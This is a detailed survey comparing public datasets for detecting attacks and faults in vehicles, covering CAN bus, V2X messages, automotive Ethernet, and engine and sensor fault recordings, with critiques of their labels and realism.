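| ROAD | One undisclosed car, mid-2010s | Driving on a dynamometer | Random frames, targeted fabrication, simulated masquerade, accelerator | Intervals for raw logs, rows for decoded logs | Three target IDs, short attacks, altered IDs |
| HCRL competition | Hyundai Avante | Mostly standing | Flood, random frames, replay, spoofing | Every frame, with attack type | Very little normal driving |
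| CrySyS | One car | Attacks added to recordings of driving | Fabrication, simulated masquerade | Separate file of false frames for fabrication | Two target signals, no reaction from the car |
| can-train-and-test | Three Chevrolets, one Subaru | Driving or standing, some attacks on replayed traffic | Nine types, including flood and spoofing | Every frame | Altered timing in some attacks, no masquerade |
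| CAN-MIRGU | One undisclosed electric car, 2016 | Driving at up to 30 mph | Flood, random frames, replay, spoofing, simulated suspension and masquerade | Every frame, whole interval for suspension | Some attacks without visible effect, low speed |
| CICIoV2024 | 2019 Ford | Immobilised | Flood, spoofing | Every frame | No listed timestamps, many identical rows |
| DAGA | 2016 Volvo V40 | Traffic from driving, with injected frames | Flood, random frames, replay | Fine enough to score short windows | One car, no masquerade |

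ROAD and CAN-MIRGU are the best starting points for a group that needs subtle attacks on genuine traffic. CAN-MIRGU is easier to use because it has frame labels and original IDs. Rajapaksha and colleagues released it under a licence that lets anyone share and adapt it with credit. For testing on unfamiliar vehicles, can-train-and-test is the best choice in the table.

### Little new CAN data in 2025 and 2026

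Recent papers still rely mostly on these datasets or older ones. Koltai and colleagues' 2026 comparison includes no dataset newer than CrySyS. *CANMentor*, from November 2026, uses ROAD and Car-Hacking. Hegde and colleagues also test on a dataset called GEM-CAN, but they don't describe its vehicle, attacks or labels, so readers can't interpret the result.

The 2025 survey *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network* compared detectors on new recordings from a bus with three ECUs. The recordings include random diagnostic messages, which ROAD lacks, but a bus with so few ECUs has much less varied traffic than a complete car.

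ROAD, can-train-and-test, CAN-MIRGU and CICIoV2024 also still lack the longer frames of CAN FD, which have room for many more signals. Their frames carry at most eight bytes of data, so none of the four can be used to test whether a detector handles the longer ones.

### Questions about traffic instead of alarms

The *CAN-QA* benchmark (Chen, Deevi and colleagues, April 2026) tests whether a language model can answer questions about a short stretch of CAN traffic. It is meant to show whether models can help an analyst understand an incident, which requires more than labeling traffic as normal or attack.

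Their program turned the Car-Hacking recordings into 33,128 questions, half of them true-or-false and half multiple-choice. It converts each stretch of traffic into text, fills in a question template and calculates the correct answer. The questions cover ten topics, including message timing, unusual IDs, changes in the data and errors in the recording. For example, one question is whether more than 30 different IDs appear, and another is which timing pattern fits the traffic best.

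Chen and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which they considered small enough to run inside a vehicle. The models answered 47% to 59% of the true-or-false questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They answered 25% to 40% of the four-option multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Including five worked examples in the prompt raised one model's true-or-false score from about 59% to 69%. A model with 14 billion parameters reached 66.7% without examples, so the small models' results don't show what larger models can do.

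Some of the questions don't test what they seem to, because the text given to the model includes the dataset's own attack labels. One type of question asks whether a single frame is an attack and hides that frame's label, but leaves the labels of the surrounding frames visible. The best of three models that Chen and colleagues examined more closely scored 94.8% on these questions, but it may have inferred the answers from the other labels without recognising the attacks.

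Other questions, about whether a value is unusual compared with the whole dataset, may be impossible to answer because the prompt, as Chen and colleagues describe it, contains only the traffic and the question. The three models scored about 12% on multiple-choice questions about how data changes compared with normal traffic, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Missing information could explain part of this low score, so the score isn't clear evidence of poor reasoning.

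The benchmark also treats the three most frequent IDs as safety-critical, although frequency doesn't indicate what a message controls. CAN-QA is therefore a better test of whether a model can count and compare log entries than of whether it understands a dangerous attack. It also uses recordings from Car-Hacking, which contain message floods and come from a stationary car. The program can generate questions from other recordings, so a version based on CAN-MIRGU could at least include questions about masquerades and a moving car.

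## Which datasets cover messages between vehicles and automotive Ethernet?

CAN datasets don't help test a detector of false radio messages. The regular V2X broadcasts are called Cooperative Awareness Messages in Europe and Basic Safety Messages in North America, and each has a digital signature. An outsider can therefore do little except interfere with the radio signal (Ansari, Petit and colleagues, *VASP*, 2023). An attacker who wants other vehicles to accept a false position needs a valid key, either their own or a stolen one.

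A valid signature doesn't prove that the position in a message is true. Misbehaviour detection is the search for false content in correctly signed messages. It covers faults as well as attacks, because a car with a broken satellite receiver also signs its wrong positions.

### VeReMi: 225 simulations of Luxembourg traffic

Van der Heijden and colleagues built VeReMi (2018) from an existing traffic simulation of Luxembourg, using an area of about 4 by 0.9 km with several types of road. A second program simulated the radio link, including signals that bounce off the ground and buildings. Each run covers 100 seconds, and every vehicle broadcasts once a second.

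The starting time determines the amount of traffic. A run has 35 to 39 vehicles at 3 a.m., about 100 at 5 a.m. and about 500 at 7 a.m. Each vehicle has a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of being an attacker, depending on the run, and all attackers in a run falsify their position in the same way:

| Attack | Reported position |
|---|---|
| Constant | The same fixed point in every message |
| Constant offset | The true position shifted by 250 m along one axis and 150 m along the other |
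| Random | A new random point anywhere in the area |
| Random offset | A new random point up to 300 m from the true position along each axis |
| Eventual stop | The true position at first, then one point repeatedly |

With five repetitions of each combination, this makes 5 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 225 runs.

The eventual stop may be less gradual than the name implies. The chance of stopping rises by 2.5 percentage points at each position update, ten times a second. Taken literally, this means that 78% of these attackers "stop" within one second and all of them within four, so a detector would receive very little genuine data first.

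Each vehicle's log records the vehicle's position ten times a second and every message it received, with the signal strength and the claimed sender, position and speed. A separate ground-truth file lists the sender's true position and speed for every message, along with the type of attack, or 0 if the sender was honest. Researchers run a detector on the logs and check its results against the ground-truth file.

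Every vehicle that receives a message logs it, so the busy 7 a.m. runs account for 95% of the 39.1 million receptions. A score pooled over all runs therefore gives almost no information about detection on quiet roads. The runs are also short, with a vehicle sending about 42 messages in a busy run and 27 in a quiet one, so a detector has little time to build up trust in a sender.

### Checking a false position

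Suppose a car drives at 14 m/s and reports this speed correctly. A receiver stands 100 m behind it and applies two of the checks that van der Heijden and colleagues tested. The speed check, the plausibility test described earlier, raises an alarm if the speed implied by two successive positions differs from the reported speed by more than a limit, here 10 m/s. The range check raises an alarm if the reported position is too far away for the message to have arrived by radio, here more than 500 m.

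With invented positions inside VeReMi's area, the receiver gets these results one second later:

| Attack | Distance between reported positions | Difference from reported speed | Reported distance from receiver | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 m | 0 m/s | 114 m | None |
| Constant | 0 m | 14 m/s | 1,662 m | Both checks |
| Constant offset | 14 m | 0 m/s | 394 m | None |
| Random | 3,041 m | 3,027 m/s | 2,010 m | Both checks |
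| Random offset | 407 m | 393 m/s | 112 m | Speed check |
| Eventual stop | 0 m | 14 m/s | 100 m | Speed check |

The constant offset passes both checks because the false positions move exactly as the car does, even though they are 292 m from the true ones. Signal strength might expose the offset, since a transmission from 114 m away should usually be stronger than one from 394 m.

A stricter limit would catch smaller contradictions but also cause false alarms. A car that sends correct data and brakes from 14 m/s at 8 m/s² covers 10 m in one second and then reports a speed of 6 m/s. The 4 m/s difference between its average and reported speeds would trigger an alarm at a limit of 2.5 m/s, the strictest that van der Heijden and colleagues tried.

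Van der Heijden and colleagues' results on VeReMi mostly follow the same pattern. The range check with a generous limit worked well against constant and random positions, and the speed check caught random offsets surprisingly well, but neither worked well against constant offsets. The speed check did worse on constant positions than the example suggests, partly because honest cars braking at traffic lights also looked suspicious. The range check also can't detect a constant false position when the receiving car is near it. They conclude that detectors should combine such checks.

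### The Extension and its faults

Van der Heijden and colleagues acknowledged that their five position attacks were only a start. *VeReMi Extension* (Kamel, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) added more attacks, more data and a model of sensor errors. With these errors, honest cars also report slightly wrong positions, so a detector can't be as strict.

VeReMi's *Extension* page describes recordings from rush hour (7 to 9 a.m.), a quieter period (2 to 4 p.m.) and a full day in which all types of misbehaviour occur together. Vehicles can now send false speeds as well as false positions, send correct data late, flood the radio channel or replay old data. In a Sybil attack, one vehicle pretends to be several, for example to fake a traffic jam. The page lists 18 types, but a paper that uses the data lists 19, including "DoS Disruptive", which the page omits.

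The page also distinguishes malfunctions from malicious attacks, but its list doesn't mark which types are which. In the original VeReMi paper, van der Heijden and colleagues compared the random position to a broken GPS receiver and considered it more like a fault than an attack. A stuck speed sensor and an attacker who always reports the same speed would produce the same messages, so the Extension can test whether a detector notices the anomaly but hardly whether it identifies the cause. To separate the two, Ansari and colleagues assume that faults are transient and attacks persistent, but a permanently broken sensor would contradict this.

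### Where the labels come from

Users of the Extension have to make their own labels. VeReMi's *Datasets* page lists ground-truth labels as a feature of the original dataset but not of the Extension. Sedar, Kalalas and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments*, compared each transmitted value with the ground truth and labelled the message 1 if they differed and 0 if they matched. (They call their data VeReMi, but its 19 types of misbehaviour are those of the Extension.)

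This rule needs a tolerance if sensor errors make a non-attacking car's report differ slightly from the truth, but the description of the labelling doesn't mention one. The rule also gives a 0 to an attacker's message that happens to be true, such as a reported speed of zero while the car waits at a red light. A flood of correct messages would also get zeros, because only their rate is wrong. Two groups may therefore end up with different labels, as with the Eindhoven dataset.

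In every Extension simulation, 30% of the vehicles misbehave, but the share of messages that are misbehaviour can be higher. *VeReMi_Extension*, a labelled copy that other researchers posted, has 3.2 million records. About 40.5% of them are misbehaviour, perhaps because vehicles that flood the channel send more messages than others.

Real roads presumably have far fewer attackers, so a larger share of a detector's alarms would be wrong. Suppose a detector catches 90% of false messages and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. Its alarms are correct 89% of the time if 30% of messages are false, but less than 2% of the time if only one message in a thousand is false.

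Some studies move even further from realistic proportions. *Privacy-Preserving Intrusion Detection in Software-defined VANET using Federated Learning with BERT* (2024) uses a sample of 50,000 normal records and about 150,000 attack records. *Improving internet of vehicles research* describes cutting VeReMi to a tenth of its size and balancing the classes with synthetic records. *Federated Learning for Misbehaviour Detection with Variational Autoencoders and Gaussian Mixture Models* (2024) adds records to the smaller class by interpolating between similar ones. Balancing can help a detector learn, but these studies no longer use the same dataset, even if they all call it VeReMi.

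### Nobody in VeReMi brakes

The simulated drivers in VeReMi never react to a false message. If an attacker pretends to have stopped in the middle of the road, the cars behind keep driving. Van der Heijden and colleagues say that the dataset is for detection and can't test how a vehicle should respond.

Ansari and colleagues make this their main criticism of both versions. Their simulation platform, VASP, has 68 attacks and two safety applications that use the messages, one to warn of emergency braking ahead and the other to warn of a collision at a junction. They rate random positions as low risk because the values look like noise, which a receiver can filter out, and constant offsets as low to medium. They consider a ghost vehicle that suddenly appears in front of a moving car much more dangerous. By this measure, most of the attacks in the original VeReMi matter little. VASP is a tool,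 but the 2024 dataset *MisbehaviorX* contains messages generated with it from simulated Boston traffic.

VeReMi's *NextGen* page presents a 2026 version that replaces Luxembourg with Ingolstadt and includes normal, cautious and aggressive drivers. It has 15 attacks, including six new ones such as pretending to brake. Every message has a label, and a threshold keeps tiny deviations from counting as attacks. The dataset comes with fixed training, validation and test sets. The test data come from a separate part of the city, so a detector can't score well by memorising particular streets. The makers report that the attacks are harder to detect than those in the Extension, which makes good detectors easier to tell apart.

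The attacks in NextGen were added to the messages after the simulation had finished. Other groups can add an attack without repeating the simulation, but the traffic can't react to it, just as in an edited CAN recording.

*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, November 2026) presents a dataset in which vehicles can react to false messages. Gaber and colleagues criticise VeReMi and NextGen for not feeding receivers' decisions back into the traffic. In their simulation, safety applications in 150 of 1,870 vehicles read incoming messages and can change the vehicle's speed. The vehicle then broadcasts its new movement to others. The data link each false message to the decision it caused, the speed command and any collision.

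In one recorded sequence, a vehicle reacts to a false message and then truthfully reports its changed movement, which influences another vehicle. This is a useful test because a detector should flag the false message but not the truthful report that results from it.

The collisions in this dataset are a poor guide to real crashes. Gaber and colleagues switched off the simulator's check that keeps a safe speed behind the car in front while a safety application controlled the vehicle. A real car would also have a driver or its own sensors that could reveal a false message.

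| | VeReMi (2018) | Extension (2020) | NextGen (2026) | Gaber and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated traffic | Luxembourg | Luxembourg | Ingolstadt | Luxembourg |
| Types of misbehaviour | 5 | 18 or 19 | 15 | 76 |
| Misbehaving vehicles | 10%, 20% or 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Radio signal measurements | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Fixed training and test sets | No | No | Yes | None described |
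| Vehicles react to false messages | No | No | No | Some |

NextGen is the best starting point of the four for a new detector that reads only message content, because its labels and split are the same for everyone. A detector that also uses signal strength needs the original VeReMi or the data from Gaber and colleagues.

VeReMi is still used. In April 2026, Ghiro, Pezzoni and colleagues used it in *Physics joins AI* to test a detector that combines machine learning with a check of whether a message is physically plausible, partly to separate faults from attacks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* uses it to study missing data. Because VeReMi's records are complete, the researchers deleted up to 20% of the values themselves. With 20% missing at random, their detector still had an F1 of 0.88 on constant positions. They also tested it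 on random speeds and delayed messages, which the original VeReMi doesn't have, so the dataset again seems to be the VeReMi Extension.

### Real messages, but no attacks

Almost all labelled attacks in V2X data come from simulation, while the large collections of real messages have no attacks. These collections include the Safety Pilot data from Michigan and the much newer *CAMASA* (Iandolo, Savarese and colleagues, 2026). *CAMASA* has over 40 million awareness messages and 2 million hazard warnings, which roadside receivers in the Italian city of Modena collected over several months from production cars, mostly Volkswagens. Its abstract gives over 14,000 km of reconstructed driving, but a table gives 103,054 km, which may count the same stretch once for each receiver in range.

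*CAMASA* could be used to measure how often a detector raises false alarms in real traffic, which simulation can't determine. Its real cars sent a message about every 0.4 seconds on average, compared with once a second in VeReMi. A car at 14 m/s therefore moves 5.6 m between messages instead of 14 m, so a limit on how far a car can move between messages would need adjusting. The raw messages are better for measuring false alarms, because the processed version fills gaps with interpolated values that no car sent.

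The US Department of Transportation's library has a dataset of simulated attacks on safety messages, *Cybersecurity Testbed for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). The simulation covers traffic, individual vehicles and radio messages, and is meant to show how an attack on a few vehicles spreads through a city. The catalogue entry describes a file of about 24 MB and points to further data and software elsewhere. It doesn't list the attacks or mention labels, so there is too little information to recommend the dataset as a benchmark.

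### One replayed video frame on automotive Ethernet

Newer cars also send camera images over Ethernet, often with the audio-video transport protocol (AVTP). For *Convolutional Neural Network-based Intrusion Detection System for AVTP Streams*, Jeong, Jeon and colleagues (2021) built a small physical network in which a camera sent live video through an automotive switch to a receiver. They recorded 25 minutes in the laboratory and 45 minutes in a moving car.

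The attack repeatedly injected the 36 packets of one earlier video frame while the camera kept transmitting. The receiver showed a distorted picture consisting mostly of the old frame. A driver-assistance system relying on this video might detect a clear road where there was an obstacle. The replayed packets are hard to recognise individually because the camera itself had produced them. But each packet has a sequence number, and the numbers jump back and forth when genuine and replayed packets alternate.

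The recordings contain 1.94 million normal packets and 573,130 injected ones, all labelled. Jeong and colleagues trained their neural network on the laboratory recordings and tested it on those from the car, which is a fairer test than mixing the two. Five versions of the network had F1 scores between 0.970 and 0.989. The paper defines true positives as correctly recognised normal packets, but its accuracy figures fit only if the injected packets are the positives, so the mistake is in the definition rather than the scores.

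Even these scores mean many false alarms. Based on the published precision and recall, the best version wrongly flagged about 6,800 normal packets in the 45-minute driving test and the worst about 22,300, or between two and eight a second. A warning system would have to combine many packet classifications before alerting anyone.

The dataset covers one attack on one video stream. Jeong and colleagues describe four other active attacks on automotive Ethernet, including floods and random packets, but the data doesn't contain them. They drove the test network around in a car, but it wasn't the car's own network.

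### SOME/IP: traffic from a program

Much of the remaining Ethernet traffic consists of requests, responses and notifications in the SOME/IP format. In *SOME/IP Intrusion Detection using Deep Learning-based Sequential Models in Automotive Ethernet Networks*, Alkhatib, Ghauch and Danger (2021) found no public dataset of these messages, so they generated one. They used an existing program to simulate eight clients, eight servers and an attacker who can read all the traffic and impersonate any device.

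The four types of attack all break the rules of the protocol: a request gets no response, a response arrives without a request, a device answers an error message with an error, or a device answers a notification with an error. A model that checks packets one at a time would miss most of these attacks, because each packet can be valid by itself. The labels therefore apply to whole exchanges between a client and a server, with at most one type of attack in each.

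The dataset is small. Alkhatib and colleagues report 2,807 "packets" for training and 2,771 for testing, but the training file is 132 MB, or about 47,000 bytes per "packet", far more than an ordinary Ethernet packet can hold. Each is probably an exchange of up to 60 packets. Only 574 examples contain an attack. The rarest attack type has 39 examples for training and 54 for testing, so missing one in testing lowers recall for that type by almost two percentage points.

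Fixed rules could also catch these attacks. A program that keeps a list of open requests would detect a missing or surplus response without any training. None of the attacks sends a false speed or sensor reading while following the protocol, as the Ethernet counterpart of a CAN masquerade would. Three years later, Liu and colleagues also generated their own data for the SOME/IP detector with the near-perfect scores.

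The AVTP and SOME/IP datasets provide very little evidence compared with the CAN datasets. Neither contains traffic from a production car's own Ethernet network, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a detector would work on such a network.

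## Which datasets contain labelled faults or disturbed sensors?

Nearly all the anomalies in the CAN, V2X and Ethernet datasets are attacks. Problems in a vehicle's physical parts can also cause anomalies in CAN traffic, according to Özdemir and colleagues, but recordings of such problems are scarce. In *Representative Dataset Generation Framework for AI-based Failure Analysis during real-time Validation*, Abboush, Knieke and Rausch (2024) write that public real-world data with faulty behaviour is very rare in the automotive field because test data is confidential. Most available fault data therefore comes from test rigs, engine benches and simulations.

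### What a faulty sensor reports

Abboush and colleagues list nine types of sensor and actuator fault. The table shows five of them applied to an invented engine speed that rises by 100 rpm per reading. Each fault starts at the third reading. x(t) is the true value at reading t, and y(t) is the value the sensor reports.

| Fault | Formula | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | y(t) = x(t) | 2,000 | 2,100 | 2,200 | 2,300 | 2,400 |
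| Gain of +10% | y(t) = 1.1 × x(t) | 2,000 | 2,100 | 2,420 | 2,530 | 2,640 |
| Offset of 300 rpm | y(t) = x(t) + 300 | 2,000 | 2,100 | 2,500 | 2,600 | 2,700 |
| Noise | y(t) = x(t) + random error | 2,000 | 2,100 | 2,160 | 2,355 | 2,390 |
| Delay of two readings | y(t) = x(t − 2) | 2,000 | 2,100 | 2,000 | 2,100 | 2,200 |
| Stuck value | y(t) = x(3) | 2,000 | 2,100 | 2,200 | 2,200 | 2,200 |

The other four types are drift (an error that grows over time), spikes, lost messages and "hard-over", in which the signal jumps to the end of its range.

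Every value in the table is a possible engine speed, so a range check would not detect the fault. The stuck sensor reports the correct value at first, and would continue to do so for as long as the engine speed stayed constant. A gain fault on the accelerator pedal likewise has no effect while the pedal is at zero. A label that marks when a fault is present may therefore include periods when the data is the same as it would be without the fault, and no detector could find the fault in those periods.

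### Faults switched on during a simulated drive

Abboush, Knieke and Rausch, at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany, inject their faults on a hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) rig. One computer simulates the car, the driver and the traffic in real time. A second runs the control software in place of a production ECU, and the two exchange signals over a CAN bus.

The fault injector works at this connection, altering a signal as it passes through without changing the control software or the simulated car. The user chooses the fault type, the signal it affects, and when it starts and ends. In their case study, the group injected faults into the accelerator pedal position and the engine speed, using the nine types singly and in 15 combinations.

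The simulated car can react to a fault, unlike the car in an edited recording. For example, if the control software receives a pedal position that is too high, it should open the throttle further, and the simulated driver may then ease off the pedal.

Two further studies from Clausthal use recordings of a gasoline car and an electric car made this way: *Fault Detection and Explainable Classification in Automotive HIL Validation via Denoising Autoencoders* by Abboush, Ouarrad and Rausch (2026) and *LLM Ensemble Fault Classification for Automotive HiL Validation* by Ouarrad, Abboush and Rausch (2026). Each recording has about 7,700 samples, taken every 0.01 seconds, and lasts about 77 seconds. The analysis uses seconds 15 to 45, when the fault is active and stable.

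The recordings cover ten classes of single fault:

| Simulated car and drive | Fault classes |
|---|---|
| Gasoline, non-urban | Accelerator pedal, brake pedal, engine speed, steering, throttle |
| Electric, highway | High-voltage battery, rear motor speed, steering |
| Gasoline, urban | Accelerator pedal gain, engine speed noise |

(The ensemble study describes the first drive as a highway drive, although it has the same five faults and the data otherwise seems to be the same.)

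For every faulty run, the researchers also record a healthy run of the same drive. They need it because a signal's value alone reveals little: a high engine speed could come from a fault or from a hill. In *Knowledge-Graph-Guided Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Explainable Root Cause Analysis*, Ouarrad, Abboush and Rausch (2026) give the calculation. For each signal and time window, they subtract the healthy average from the faulty average and divide the size of this difference by the healthy run's standard deviation:

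z = |faulty average − healthy average| / standard deviation of the healthy run

If the pedal position averages 40% in the healthy run, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and 46% in the faulty run, then z is 6 / 2 = 3. Some signals hardly move, so the researchers also set a minimum standard deviation to prevent trivial differences from producing a very large z.

This comparison makes sense for test engineers, whose rig can repeat a drive almost exactly, but a car on the road has no fault-free recording of the same drive. The Clausthal group uses the fault-free recording to identify which fault occurred. To detect faults, Abboush and colleagues use a neural network trained only on healthy signals, which reached F1 scores of 0.97 on the gasoline car and 0.98 on the electric one.

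The published accuracies for the identification step are consistent with test sets of only 48, 26 and 18 labelled five-second windows, so one wrong answer lowers accuracy by between two and six percentage points. The example windows given to the language models came from the same runs as the test windows, which makes the task easier than identifying a fault in a new run.

Neither study lists a download source for the recordings. Other groups with a similar rig can copy the method, but they can't test a detector on the same faults, so this data doesn't yet serve as a benchmark.

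### A real engine with false pressure readings

The best downloadable alternative is LiU-ICE, from Linköping University in Sweden. *The LiU-ICE Benchmark* (Jung, Frisk and Krysander, 2024) describes 25 runs of a real four-cylinder turbocharged engine on a test bench. Each run follows the same standard driving cycle, which takes about 30 minutes and goes from city to highway speeds. The data contains eight sensor signals and two control signals, sampled 20 times a second.

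Two runs have no fault. Twenty-one have a gain fault in one of three sensors, which measure the pressure after the intercooler, the pressure in the intake manifold and the flow of air into the engine. These faults range from −20% to +15%. The researchers fed the false values into the engine's control unit, so the engine responded to them. In the remaining two runs, they opened a valve to create a real leak, 4 or 6 mm in diameter, in the intake manifold.

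Jung and colleagues also supply the structure of a mathematical model of the engine. It has 94 equations and 90 unknowns, so the four spare equations can serve as checks. For example, a program might estimate the manifold pressure from other measurements and compare it with the sensor's reading. According to their analysis, the model's structure is in principle enough to detect all four kinds of fault and tell them apart. But they don't publish the model's parameter values, so users have to estimate these from the data.

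LiU-ICE has a fixed split into training and test runs, which the researchers used for a competition in 2024. They left some fault scenarios out of the training data because a manufacturer could never record them all.

However, every fault starts about 120 seconds into the run and lasts until the end. A detector trained on labelled rows could therefore learn to raise an alarm after two minutes rather than recognise the fault, especially if it reads the time column in the files. Users should remove that column and check for false alarms on the two healthy runs, which contain the only normal highway driving in the dataset.

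### Cutting the power to a Ford's engine parts

Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which made the ROAD attack dataset, has also published recordings of faults in a complete car. Hespeler, Moriano and colleagues (2025) put a 2013 Ford Fusion Hybrid on a dynamometer for *Temporal cross-validation impacts multivariate time series subsequence anomaly detection evaluation*. The car stood still while somebody repeatedly pressed the accelerator to start the combustion engine. A small computer recorded the CAN traffic and used a relay to cut the power to an injector six times in one recording and to a spark plug five times in another.

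The researchers decoded the traffic with CAN-D, the method for recovering signals without the manufacturer's database. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Multivariate Time Series Intermittent Fault Detection in Controller Area Network (CAN)* (2024) is a free download of the decoded data, with a label in every row and the exact start and end of each fault.

| | Injector | Spark plug |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | 328 | 311 |
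| Rows | 2,490 | 1,500 |
| Rows labelled as faulty | 1,172 (47%) | 781 (52%) |
| Faults | 6 | 5 |
| Length of each fault | 9 to 25 seconds | 4 to 23 seconds |

The paper gives a rate of 100 rows a second, but the download page gives 10. The download page must be right, because the injector faults last 117.1 seconds in total and fill 1,172 rows. The two recordings therefore last about 4 minutes and 2.5 minutes.

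The dataset contains very little normal data, and that data is fragmented. According to the timestamps, both recordings start with a fault already present, and the longest fault-free stretch lasts about 32 seconds. A detector that learns only from normal driving would have almost no training data. The dataset suits supervised detectors better, but their scores still depend heavily on how users split such short recordings.

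The labels record the relay's state rather than the engine's behaviour, so some rows labelled as faulty may look normal. The combustion engine in a hybrid car often stops, and an unpowered spark plug should make little difference while it is off. Which cylinders lost power is also uncertain, since the description identifies both only as "likely". Unlike an edited recording, however, the dataset captures the effects of real faults across hundreds of signals.

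The relay interrupted parts of the engine but did not disturb the network. *CAN Communication LOG based on IEC62228-2019 with EFT Injection* instead contains CAN communication recorded under deliberate electrical disturbances, so it may help with detecting bad wiring or interference.

### PATH: 284 anomalies in a simulated electric car

Simulation can provide the long recordings that the Ford data lacks. In *PATH*, Correia, Goos and colleagues (2024), from Leiden University and Mercedes-Benz, simulated an electric car on 33 standard driving cycles. They ran each cycle about a hundred times with random battery temperatures and charge levels. The dataset has 3,557 recordings, covering roughly 1,200 hours of driving, with 16 signals recorded ten times a second.

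To make the 284 anomalous recordings, they changed the simulated car or its surroundings instead of editing the results:

| Change | From the start | Partway through |
|---|---|---|
| No braking by the electric motor | 32 | 33 |
| Headwind of 5 m/s | 31 | 33 |
| Cooling pump displacement reduced by 10% | 23 | 1 |
| Requested motor torque reduced by 10% | 33 | 32 |
| Wheel diameter increased by 10% | 33 | 0 |
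| Driver reacts four times more slowly | 33 | 0 |

The changes affect other parts of the car realistically. Without motor braking, for instance, the battery no longer recharges when the car slows down, and the driver has to use the brake pedal more.

Correia and colleagues also repeated the anomalous simulations without the change, starting from the same battery state. They found that the weaker cooling pump often made no difference, because a battery that starts below 20 °C needs no cooling at first, and they discarded those recordings. This check avoids labelling faults that don't affect the data, and other dataset makers could use it wherever they can repeat a drive.

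A third of the anomalies, though, come from the weather (a headwind) or the driver (driving slowly) rather than from a vehicle fault. A detector should perhaps notice these too, but repairing the vehicle would not prevent them. Anyone who wants to measure fault detection should report the scores for each type of anomaly separately.

PATH is free to download and has three fixed splits into training and test data. One version leaves some anomalies in the training data because real recordings are rarely free of them. On this version, the best of eight detectors had an F1 of only 0.58, even with the best alarm threshold for the test data. Good detectors are therefore easier to tell apart on PATH than on Car-Hacking.

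RWTH Aachen University published a similar dataset for diesel engines, *Automotive Diesel Engine Dataset Including Faults* (2026). It is also simulated and includes 15 driving cycles, both standard tests and real drives. Linköping's *TCSI Engine Simulation Testbed* instead lets users simulate an engine and switch on one of 11 faults. This is useful for experiments, but groups that choose their own settings will again produce different anomalies.

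### Trucks in everyday use

None of these faults developed by itself. To record faults that do, researchers need to monitor vehicles in use for months until something starts to fail, and truck fleets are a natural source of such data. *EngineAD* (Hojjati, Roth and colleagues, 2026) contains data collected over six months from 25 trucks of the same model. Readings were taken every second from 13 engine sensors, which measured quantities such as pressure, temperature and fuel rate. Technicians studied the readings and the maintenance reports, then labelled the data as normal or as showing signs of a possible engine defect.

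These anomalies are much more realistic than a severed wire, but the labels are less certain because the technicians relied partly on the same readings that a detector receives. If a defect left no trace that they recognised and no entry in a maintenance report, the data would count as normal, and a correct detection would count as a false alarm.

The published data is also hard to interpret. To protect the company's secrets, Hojjati and colleagues used principal component analysis, a standard method of compressing related measurements, to replace the 13 readings with eight mixtures of them that preserve 95% of the variation. Users can't tell oil pressure from temperature, so they can't apply engineering rules about how the two should behave or find out which part is failing. The missing 5% might also matter, because an early defect may cause only small changes.

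The researchers tested nine detectors, training each one separately for every truck. Each detector's average F1 was 0.64 or 0.65, but one simple method scored 0.93 on one truck and 0.21 on another. The researchers attribute the low scores to subtle anomalies. Scores may also differ because some trucks have a larger share of anomalous data, which makes a high F1 easier to reach, but the paper doesn't report these shares. It describes the dataset as a public release, although users have to request access.

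*SCANIA Component X Dataset* comes from a fleet of Scania trucks and covers one undisclosed engine component. It combines repair records with operating data, stored as counters and histograms. A histogram might show how many hours an engine spent in each temperature range, but not what happened in the seconds before a fault. The dataset is therefore better for predicting when a part will need repair than for testing a detector that has to react while the truck is moving.

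### Cameras, lidar and false positions

Faults in the sensors that perceive the road are harder to study with public data. Some researchers add faults to ordinary driving data, as others did with the Safety Pilot messages. Ouarrad and colleagues describe an experiment in which Safavi and colleagues used a fixed statistical model to inject four types of sensor fault into A2D2, Audi's dataset of real driving. Safavi's group detected 99.84% of the faults correctly, but the faults were not part of Audi's dataset, so this high score depends on which ones the group chose to add.

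*Autonomous Vehicle dataset for Anomaly detection* (Pallapothu, Gopi Krishna and colleagues, 2025) provides speeds, rotations and positions of self-driving cars from a traffic simulator, with labels marking the false values that an attacker had injected. Only subscribers to the IEEE's data service can download the files. The public description doesn't give the number of recordings or the size of the false values, which makes the dataset difficult to judge before paying. It mentions no camera images or lidar data.

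The false positions in VeReMi can't fill this gap, because an attacker there sends a wrong position to others but still knows the right one, so its own car drives normally. A car whose satellite receiver is faulty or deceived by false signals may itself steer the wrong way. A dataset for this case would need the receiver's output together with the car's wheel speeds, steering and true path.

The easiest way to create labelled faults in camera and lidar data is to alter existing recordings. A program can blur an image, cover part of it or delete some of the lidar points, and record exactly what it changed. Computer-vision researchers use such data mainly to measure how many cars or pedestrians an object detector misses under bad conditions. Detecting the disturbance itself is a different task, because a camera monitor should raise an alarm when the lens is dirty even if the road is empty.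 Edited images also share the main weakness of edited CAN recordings, which is that the car never reacts to the altered data.

Image researchers also call unusual objects on the road anomalies, but these objects are not sensor faults. A camera that shows a sofa lying on the motorway is working correctly, and the car should slow down or steer around the sofa. The labels in such datasets mark a region of the image rather than a period in which a sensor failed. A detector that finds such objects could still miss a broken camera.

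### How fault data differs from attack data

Fault datasets come mainly from specialists in engines, vehicle testing and maintenance, often with help from industry, while security researchers made most of the attack datasets.

| Dataset | Source | Anomalies | Labels | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clausthal | HIL rig | Ten classes of injected fault | Fault class and active period | No download given |
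| LiU-ICE | Real engine on a bench | Three faulty sensors, one leak | Fault and size for each run | Free download |
| Ford Fusion | Real car, standing still | Power cut to injector or spark plug | Every row | Free download |
| PATH | Simulated electric car | Six changes to car, driver or wind | Each recording, with start of the anomaly | Free download |
| EngineAD | 25 trucks in use | Signs of engine defects | Technicians' judgement | On request |
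| Component X | Truck fleet | Problems with one component | Repair records | Research data archive |

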